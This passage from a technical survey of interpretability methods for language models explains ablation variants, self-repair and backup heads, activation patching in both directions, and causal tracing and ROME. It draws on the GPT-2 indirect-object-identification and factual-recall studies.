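M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. If a is the constant that minimizes the average L, no other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Drawing replacements at random gives a weighted average of the damage from different constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

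There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps per component and stops early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves.

On IOI prompts, for the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Optimal ablation is bound to do the least damage, but the size of the gap implies that most of the damage from the other three methods comes from what they insert, since all four delete the same information. However, the constant that optimal ablation finds may be a value the component never produces, so a small effect means that the model could perform nearly as well with some constant in the component's place.

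The choice of ablation method matters less for ranking components than for measuring their effects. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from inserting values from closely matched prompts with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Mean or resample ablation is therefore usually good enough for finding candidates, and zero ablation is a poor default.

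### The reference distribution

Mean and resample ablation both take their replacements from a set of prompts called the reference distribution, and they remove only the information that varies across that set. If Wang and colleagues had averaged each head's output over ordinary IOI sentences, the average would still have contained the information that a name occurs twice, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. The model could have gone on using that information, and a head that detects repetition would have looked less important than it is.

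Wang and colleagues instead averaged activations over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". These sentences have no repeated name and no single plausible answer. The average still contains the information they share with IOI sentences, such as the fact that a head is writing a name. They also averaged each template separately, because a position may hold a noun in one template and a verb in another, and mixing them would have removed grammatical information as well. They used these averages for all their knockouts, including those used to score a circuit.

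The reference distribution also determines whether an ablation should keep the constant 5 in the earlier example. If the head writes about 5 on all text, the constant is background and should be kept. If the head writes 5 only when a name is repeated and 0 otherwise, the constant is information that the task requires. Mean ablation over IOI prompts would keep it, while mean ablation over three-name sentences would replace it with 0, as zero ablation does. No kind of ablation is therefore right for every purpose, and the claim that a head matters is incomplete without specifying what the replacement removed.

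### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. To check that they hadn't missed any, they knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured again which heads directly affected the logits and found new ones. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name mover heads.

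In the intact model, four of the eight backups look much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy them, one mostly copies the subject's first occurrence, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found that it changed the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

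This is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues showed that the phenomenon also occurs outside GPT-2 small and IOI. They used a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated whole attention layers and MLPs one at a time and measured how the direct contributions of all later layers changed. In most layers and on most prompts, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution alone would have done, even though an ablation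 can also disrupt later layers. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data, using a million tokens for most models. In several model families, ablating many of the later-layer heads led to self-repair on average. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the correct logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablating them. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to the measured damage.

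### Where the repair comes from

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, so a model may learn to work with parts missing. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so McGrath and colleagues consider the guess disproved. They are right about dropout as a general explanation, but it might still contribute in GPT-2.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation and involves no later head or MLP. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the final row and lowers its standard deviation σ. The model divides by σ, so every remaining contribution grows. For a head whose output reaches only the final row, Rushing and Nanda derive:

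change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · (change in direct effect)

where σ′ is the standard deviation after the ablation. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, a drop of 0.21 where attribution would predict 0.5. A 2% change of scale has hidden more than half of the effect. If the score is a logit difference of 3.5, to which the head also contributes 0.5, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.44, so logit differences suffer less from this.

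Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough because the measurements are so noisy. The result also depends on the kind of ablation. They ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it had mattered most. The normalisation scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

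Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. As with heads A and B in the earlier two-dimensional model, removing the first component also removes the counteracting contribution, so the logit falls by less than the direct effect. No other component has replaced the ablated one. The smaller drop is the ablated component's true net effect, which the direct effect overstates.

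Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, the most active one compensated for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, so no fixed list would cover them all. On IOI, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which normally lower the logits of the names they attend to. It also finds that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

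It is less clear why backups exist. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer improves a draft of the answer in the residual stream. On this account, the first head able to move the name does so and adds a signal that stops later heads from moving it again. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. The backups also do this on some ordinary text, so "backup" seems to describe their role on IOI prompts and not a dedicated function. The suggestion doesn't fit all heads, however. Rushing and Nanda report, without a systematic test, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

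Ahmad and colleagues argue that no special response to damage is needed. They studied four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed at each step. A component that switches on when the signal disappears would produce a sudden bend. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 responded reliably and almost linearly. As the main signal weakened, 52 of these shifted towards supporting the answer and 16 shifted the other way. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same pattern, and all seven compensated.

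This is good evidence against a switch, but weaker evidence that all self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present, because a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model and takes over gradually would also produce a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity, so the set may not be typical. Their lines also describe averages over prompts rather than the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found.

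The new estimate of layer normalisation's share is at most 4.5%, far below the earlier 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one is a share of a head's direct effect on a single logit, while the new one is a share of the repair to a difference between logits, which a change of scale affects less.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and cancelling it often made the next layer write in the direction of the missing output. Ordinary correction between neighbouring layers could therefore look like self-repair in an ablation study. But the pattern is absent in GPT-2, where researchers first observed self-repair, so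 it can't fully explain self-repair.

### Controls for small and large drops

A model may use a component even if ablating it causes only a small drop in performance. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did IOI well when they knocked out any single MLP after the first, but could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of them together. The single ablations showed only that the model can do without any one of these MLPs while it has the others. McGrath and colleagues add that important components may be the most likely to have substitutes. If so, the size of the drop would be most misleading for the most important components.

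The remedy is to ablate suspected substitutes together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Gong and colleagues shorten the search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known set removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. With the three name movers as the known set, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Methods of that kind can't distinguish a backup that is completely inactive in the intact model from an irrelevant head.

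Gong and colleagues also checked whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the model's output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The original success was partly guaranteed, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. In a more independent test, holding the selected heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, sharply reduced the logit difference.

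A large drop in performance may only show general damage. The standard control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind, as Saanum and colleagues did with heads that were not induction heads. Random heads are a weak comparison if they write much smaller vectors than the heads under study, because removing them disturbs the network less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this in a vision model by using control disturbances that match the real ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block had computed. It found that compensation by other blocks depended on what the removed block had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

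The other control is to measure a behaviour that the component should not affect. Knocking out the first MLP of GPT-2 small badly damages performance on IOI, but this alone doesn't show that the MLP does anything specific to names. If removing it also ruins the model's predictions on ordinary text, the IOI result is weak evidence about how the model solves IOI.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) tests models that process images and text on two tasks, locating objects and judging how they are arranged. Removing the heads most important for locating objects also sharply reduced accuracy on arrangement, while removing heads of low importance did much less harm to either task. The paper concludes that both tasks use the same information about objects. That is plausible, but removing heads that the model needs for any question about an image would have the same effect. Distinguishing these explanations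 would require a third task that doesn't depend on objects.

When an ablation study measures two behaviours, reporting the damage to each separately is better than combining them into one index. Saldaña Ulloa tried to build such an index for comprehension and production in language models but withdrew it. A few ablations did so much more damage than the rest that the index mostly reflected whichever score had the larger values. The two scores also shared a term, which made them appear linked whatever the model was doing.

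Self-repair is often a smaller problem for circuit research than these examples suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher looking for a circuit only needs to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. The risk is greatest for borderline components and on narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation scale fixed during the ablation, to keep the network closer to its normal operation.

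## Swapping activations between runs: activation patching

Ablating a component removes everything in its activation that depends on the prompt. If performance drops, losing any part of that information could be the cause. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", for example, its activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer activation patching in most situations because it can test one of these at a time. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", save an activation, and insert it into the run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

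### Three runs

The method needs two prompts. On the clean prompt, the model shows the behaviour. The corrupted prompt has the same number of tokens but differs in the decisive detail. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" (answer: "Mary")
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" (answer: "John")

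The score on both prompts is the logit difference in favour of "Mary", so it is positive on the first and negative on the second. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
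3. Patched run: run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value. Let the rest of the network continue as usual and record the score.

In mediation analysis, the change in score between the second and third runs is called the component's indirect effect. Researchers repeat the third run for every component and position of interest, average the effects over many prompt pairs, and plot them as a map, usually with layers on one axis and positions on the other.

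The correct values of some cells in the map are known in advance, which helps in finding bugs. In GPT-2, a position can only receive information from earlier positions, so the two runs are identical before the second "John" (S2), and patching any position before S2 must change nothing. Replacing the row at S2 before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it must restore the clean score exactly. Replacing the row at END after the last layer must also restore it exactly, because the model computes its prediction from that row alone.

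Each patch takes one forward pass per prompt pair. This pair has 14 tokens, so patching GPT-2 small's residual stream before each of its 12 layers at every position takes 168 passes. Patching every head at every position takes 2,016, and patching every neuron takes more than half a million. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 passes. Researchers can reduce the number of passes by skipping positions where the two runs are identical, or by patching each head at all positions at once and then testing individual positions only for the heads that matter.

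Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream at each layer and position first, then the outputs of attention layers and MLPs, and then single heads or neurons. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, covers a similar range by patching whole layers, individual heads, chosen positions, and the query, key and value vectors inside heads.

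### The normalised effect

Raw changes in score are hard to compare between prompts, so researchers divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −4 and the patched score is 1, the effect is (1 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.625. A value of 0 means that the patch left the corrupted score unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. Averaging the scores over prompt pairs before dividing is safer than averaging the per-pair effects, because a pair with nearly equal clean and corrupted scores has a denominator close to zero and can dominate the average.

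Values can fall below 0. For example, a patched score of −6 gives −0.25, which means the clean activation pushed the model further from the clean answer. The negative heads in GPT-2 small have this effect on IOI because their clean outputs lower the logit of "Mary".

Values above 1 mean that the patched run favours "Mary" more strongly than the clean run. For instance, a patched score of 5 gives 1.125. This can happen when a patch restores components that support the answer but leaves those that oppose it corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a proposed circuit can therefore seem to recover all the performance when it contains only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. They call this an unsolved problem.

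Intermediate values need careful interpretation when the clean and corrupted scores are equal in size and opposite in sign, as they are here. *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023), also by Nanda, points out that setting all the logits to zero would give a logit difference of 0, and so a normalised effect of 0.5, without restoring anything. In the example above, a patch that only removed the preference for "John" would account for 0.5 of the 0.625. Recording the two logits separately helps show whether the patch raised the logit for "Mary" or only lowered the one for "John".

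### What both prompts share

A model uses many circuits on any one prompt. Nanda suggests that on IOI, some of them probably recognise English text, predict that a name comes next, favour names that have already appeared, or favour "John" because it is two to three times as common as "Mary". Most of these do the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping their activations makes little difference. Researchers can therefore study how the model chooses between the names without first understanding everything else it does with the sentence.

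However, patching can't find components that work the same way on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that deal with who the person is, but misses those that identify a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, although the model may need them to get the answer right. An effect of zero therefore shows only that a component doesn't carry the difference between these two prompts, not that it is irrelevant to the task.

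If the prompts differ in two respects, either difference could cause a large effect. This is the main reason to change one thing at a time and to use a separate pair of prompts for each property of interest. In the Colosseum example, patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate information about the language. Pairing a prompt about the Colosseum's city with one about its country would locate the components that determine which fact the model recalls.

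### Where the information is

On the John and Mary pair, the effect of patching GPT-2 small's residual stream is concentrated at S2 in the early layers. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to END, where it stays. Inserting a clean row at S2 after layer 8 has little effect because attention heads have already copied the corrupted information from S2 to END, and later layers mostly read it there.

A strong effect at S2 in layer 6 isn't evidence that layer 6 does something important, because the row also contains what earlier components wrote. The effect at S2 is already 1 before the first layer, when the model has computed nothing. The map shows where the decisive information is at each depth, but it would look the same regardless of which layers had processed that information.

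The patching map also leaves open what form the information takes. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, duplicate-token heads detect at S2 that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 then carry this result to END, where it steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Nanda describes an alternative that would give the same map. Heads in layers 7 and 8 could copy the name at S2 to END, and later heads could then copy every earlier name except that one. The model would then compute at END, rather than at S2, which name to exclude.

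The output of a single layer or head contains only what that component wrote, so patching it locates an effect more precisely. Zhang and Nanda patched each head in GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, using the same kind of corruption, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative heads, but only one of the three name movers, one of the two induction heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads. Every detected head belonged to the known circuit, so detection was good evidence that a head was involved, but non-detection was poor evidence that it wasn't, since the sweep missed six of these 13 heads, which researchers had already identified by other means. The misses were due partly to the choice of corrupted prompt and partly to the direction of the patch.

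### Restoring and breaking

The patches so far have copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. Researchers call this denoising, and they look for patches that restore the behaviour. In noising, they insert corrupted activations into the clean run and look for patches that break the behaviour. Despite the names, neither direction needs random noise. With the formula above, a noising patch scores 1 if it does no damage and 0 if it destroys the behaviour.

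The two directions can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a small circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Suppose A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. Restoring A in the corrupted run leaves only A on, while corrupting A in the clean run leaves only B on.

| | C needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough for C |
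|---|---|---|
| Denoising: restore A in the corrupted run | C stays off, so nothing changes | C comes on, so the behaviour returns |
| Noising: corrupt A in the clean run | C goes off, so the behaviour is lost | C stays on, so nothing changes |

If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), denoising finds only C, while noising finds all three components. If either input is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. (In the guide's own paragraph on the OR gate, the word "denoising" appears twice where the argument requires "noising".)

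*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, the ADDER gate, where A and B each contribute part of the effect. If each contributes half, restoring either one recovers half of the behaviour and corrupting either one removes half, so patching in either direction finds both components. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of gate is present should patch in both directions, which takes twice the computation. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) does this and combines the two resulting circuits.

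Backup heads resemble an OR gate, since another head can take over when researchers corrupt one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND gates arise where a later head depends on an earlier one, but the later head must also depend on something else. In a plain chain, each component depends only on the output of the one before, so restoring the first lets the rest recompute their clean values, and denoising finds them all.

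In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, because corrupting any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace".

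A narrower corruption can solve this problem. If the corrupted prompt changes only the first word, it still contains "Peace", so restoring the head brings back "Prize". If it changes only the second word, the head's output is the same in both runs and patching it does nothing. Together, the two results show that the head carries "Nobel" and not "Peace".

### Sufficient to restore, necessary to maintain

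Heimersheim and Nanda say that if a denoising patch restores the behaviour, the activation is sufficient to restore it, and if a noising patch damages the behaviour, the activation is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. In an AND gate, each input is necessary but not sufficient for the output, while in an OR gate each input is sufficient but not necessary.

Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the rest of the run. It is sufficient only given everything that the corrupted prompt leaves intact, which in the Merkel example includes whatever leads the model to name a country. It is necessary if the behaviour fails when this activation is corrupted and the others start out clean. A denoising patch can fail even when the activation carries some of the relevant information. For example, restoring only A in an AND gate leaves the output unchanged, although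 A is one of the two inputs that C requires. An unchanged output therefore does not justify the conclusion in *PatchLens* that the information is somewhere else.

The residual stream rows at all positions before a given layer determine everything that happens afterwards, so restoring one row in the corrupted run (denoising) gives the same output as corrupting all the other rows in the clean run. A single denoising patch is therefore a much more demanding test than a single noising patch, which leaves every other row clean. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's experience that denoising tends to be insensitive and noising oversensitive. They recommend using prompts that differ only slightly to reduce both problems.

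Successful denoising doesn't identify the whole circuit, even when it fully restores the model's performance. A clean activation from layer 7 reflects the clean activations of earlier layers, and components in later layers recompute their outputs from the patched input. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads together in the corrupted run, the normalised effect was 1.04. They did not have to patch the duplicate-token heads or the name movers, though both belong to the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe what a successful denoising patch finds as a cross-section of the circuit.

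*Attribution Patching* calls sufficiency much stronger evidence than a finding that a component matters. This is reasonable because many uninteresting interventions can break a model, while few will make it produce a particular right answer. For example, setting the input embeddings to zero would destroy performance on any task but teach researchers almost nothing. The argument is weaker when damage alone can raise the score, as with the effect of 0.5 above. It is strongest when a patch makes the model output "Paris", one of many possible cities, in a sentence about the Colosseum.

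The distinction between denoising and noising also depends on the model not showing the behaviour on the corrupted prompt. In the John and Mary pair, the model performs IOI on both prompts, and only the answers differ. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns denoising into noising, so over a balanced set of such pairs the two give much the same information. To separate sufficiency from necessity on this task, Nanda suggests considering a corrupted prompt with three different names, so that the model has no repeated name to exclude.

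### One technique, several names

Researchers were changing internal vectors to test explanations before today's terminology became standard. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, studied a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. They found an equation that closely approximates the network's encoding of a command, used it to alter the encoding, and showed that the output changed as they predicted. They calculated the new vector from the equation, whereas activation patching copies it from another run.

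Two papers from April 2020 copied activations between inputs. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias and took their terms from causal mediation analysis. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, called the operation an "interchange intervention". They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Owning a pug implies owning a dog, but negation reverses the inference, so not owning a dog implies not owning a pug. They hypothesized that BERT stores the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

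This hypothesis predicts the output after every possible swap, including those that should change nothing. Geiger and colleagues tested one location in BERT with about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples. The largest set they found in which every swap gave the predicted output had 98 examples, a size very unlikely to arise by chance. However, 7 million pairs imply roughly 2,600 examples, so the set covers less than 4% of them, which is consistent with the word "partially" in the paper's title.

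Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the name "causal tracing" in 2022 for a version of denoising that creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings. Some researchers, including Nanda in 2023, later used the name for denoising in general. In their 2024 guide, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name because of this ambiguity.

| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying activations between runs, in either direction |
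| Interchange intervention | The same operation, often used to test a predicted algorithm |
| Causal tracing | Denoising, either with random noise in the embeddings or in general |
| Resample ablation | Noising |
| Causal mediation analysis | The wider theory of direct and indirect effects |

The names of the two prompts also vary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the prompt that supplies the activations the source and the one that receives them the destination. *PatchLens* calls the destination prompt the target, and work on interchange interventions calls it the base. The source can be either the clean or the corrupted prompt, and in noising it is the corrupted one. Li and Janson add that some papers use "activation patching", the most common name for the method, to mean ablation in general, so readers can't tell from the name alone where the replacement came from.

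## Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Before patching, a researcher has to choose how to corrupt the prompt and how to score the output. Either choice can change which components appear to matter. Factual recall is a good example because several groups have used different corruptions, scores and follow-up experiments to test the claim that GPT-2 XL looks up facts in its middle MLP layers.

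### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that lead GPT-2 XL to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". For causal tracing, they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They then restored clean activations and measured how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" came back.

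They used 1,000 facts that the model knew and drew the noise ten times for each. The correct token's average probability fell from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a row of the residual stream had a large effect at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected. It also had a large effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring a single row at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average.

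They also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer's output usually had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

In another experiment, they restored a row at the last subject token while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Rows from the lowest layers lost their effect, while rows from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs fixed made no such difference. Early rows therefore seem to need the middle MLPs to turn the subject's name into something useful for the answer.

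Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies those facts to the end of the prompt. Some prompts differed from the average. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, for instance, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player".

To test the hypothesis on the weights, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the output matrix W of one MLP as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key k is the activation of the MLP's hidden neurons at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser searches for a value v that makes the model predict the new object, and ROME then changes the matrix to

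W′ = W + (v − Wk)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′k equals v exactly, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 records from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for this. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true object 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the tracing effects had peaked. They took this agreement as confirmation that facts are stored there.

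### Another subject in place of noise

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with a different corruption, replacing the subject with another of the same length in tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They patched 145 pairs of prompts in both directions, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement, whether they scored by probability or by logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

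Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum preserves the information that the subject is a famous European landmark. Noise can remove that information too, so a clean activation has more to restore. On this reading, neither result is wrong, because replacement shows where the model distinguishes one landmark from another, while noise shows where it processes the subject at all.

Zhang and Nanda raise the more serious possibility that a model may stop working normally when given noisy embeddings, because its training never included them. Their evidence comes from IOI, where they corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject (S2). On clean prompts, the name movers in GPT-2 small put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the other name replaced S2, the heads behaved as usual with the names' roles exchanged. With noise at S2, the heads divided their attention between the correct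 name (0.26) and the subject (0.21).

The even split is weak evidence of a malfunction, since a head without information about which name is repeated might reasonably attend to both. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives stronger evidence. After replacement, this fully recovered the logit difference and brought the name movers' attention almost back to normal. After noise, it left the attention abnormal and gave a normalised effect of only 0.49, presumably because other information from the noisy token was still reaching the name movers.

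Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that normally helps on IOI, appear to harm performance when scored by probability or KL divergence. This head reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Replacing "45" with "01" and scoring by logit difference detected five heads, four of which earlier studies had already found. Corrupting the prompt with noise detected eight heads, including only two of those four.

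Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement over noise because it keeps the model within its normal operation. They had no independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores facts, so they could not test which method locates them more accurately, and they do not conclude that the results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise also doesn't reliably give the higher peak. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did, and on multiplication the two nearly matched.

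Meng and colleagues had checked their result with other kinds of noise, including noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings. The pattern was similar, but an embedding drawn this way still doesn't correspond to any actual subject. They also found that noise of only one standard deviation did so little damage that the effects of restoring activations were hard to see.

Later work has supported the location of the peak more than its size. Li and Janson replaced the noisy subject embeddings with the constant that does the least damage, and report that tracing then picks out the relevant components more precisely. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used noise on models that fill in masked tokens. It found the same site, early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token, though with a weaker peak than in left-to-right models. Two methods that don't depend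 on noise, knocking out MLPs and using gradients, also pointed to this site.

### Which words to change

A prompt often contains several words that matter for the answer. On IOI, changing S2 leaves both names in the sentence but makes the other name the correct answer. Replacing the first two names with unrelated ones, while leaving S2 alone, removes the correct answer from the prompt. Zhang and Nanda tried both corruptions, again with a detection threshold of two standard deviations. The table shows how many heads of each known type they detected.

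| Corrupted position | Corruption | Score | Name movers (of 3) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | Negative heads (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Replacement | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | Replacement | Probability | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| S2 | Noise | Probability | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First two names | Replacement | Logit difference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
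| First two names | Replacement | Probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First two names | Noise | Logit difference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| First two names | Noise | Probability | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For logit differences, which position was corrupted mattered more than whether it was corrupted by noise or replacement. When "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, restoring an S-inhibition head can steer attention to the right position, but there is no "Mary" there to copy. Restoring a name mover's output brings the name back directly. When only S2 changes, both names are still available, and restoring the heads that determine which one to copy has a large effect.

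A researcher who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that most name movers were irrelevant, and running only the second would have meant missing all the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise trying different positions. Neither experiment identified one of the duplicate-token heads, so agreement between several corruptions wouldn't show that the list of heads is complete.

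### What each score rewards

Probability rewards anything that makes the correct token more likely relative to the whole vocabulary, while the logit difference considers only one wrong answer. KL divergence compares the entire output distribution with that of the clean run, and the effect of a patch is

KL effect = KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

which is positive if the patch brings the output closer to the clean run.

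Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most patching effects are roughly linear and additive in the logits, whereas probability is exponential in them. If a component adds 2 to the correct token's logit, it raises a probability of 1% to about 7%, 50% to 88%, and 99% to 99.9%. The effect on the logit is the same each time, but the effect on probability is large only when the model is undecided. Plots of probability therefore tend to show a few sharp peaks. Accuracy is an extreme case, because a component can supply half the logit increase that the correct token needs to become the model's top answer without changing accuracy at all.

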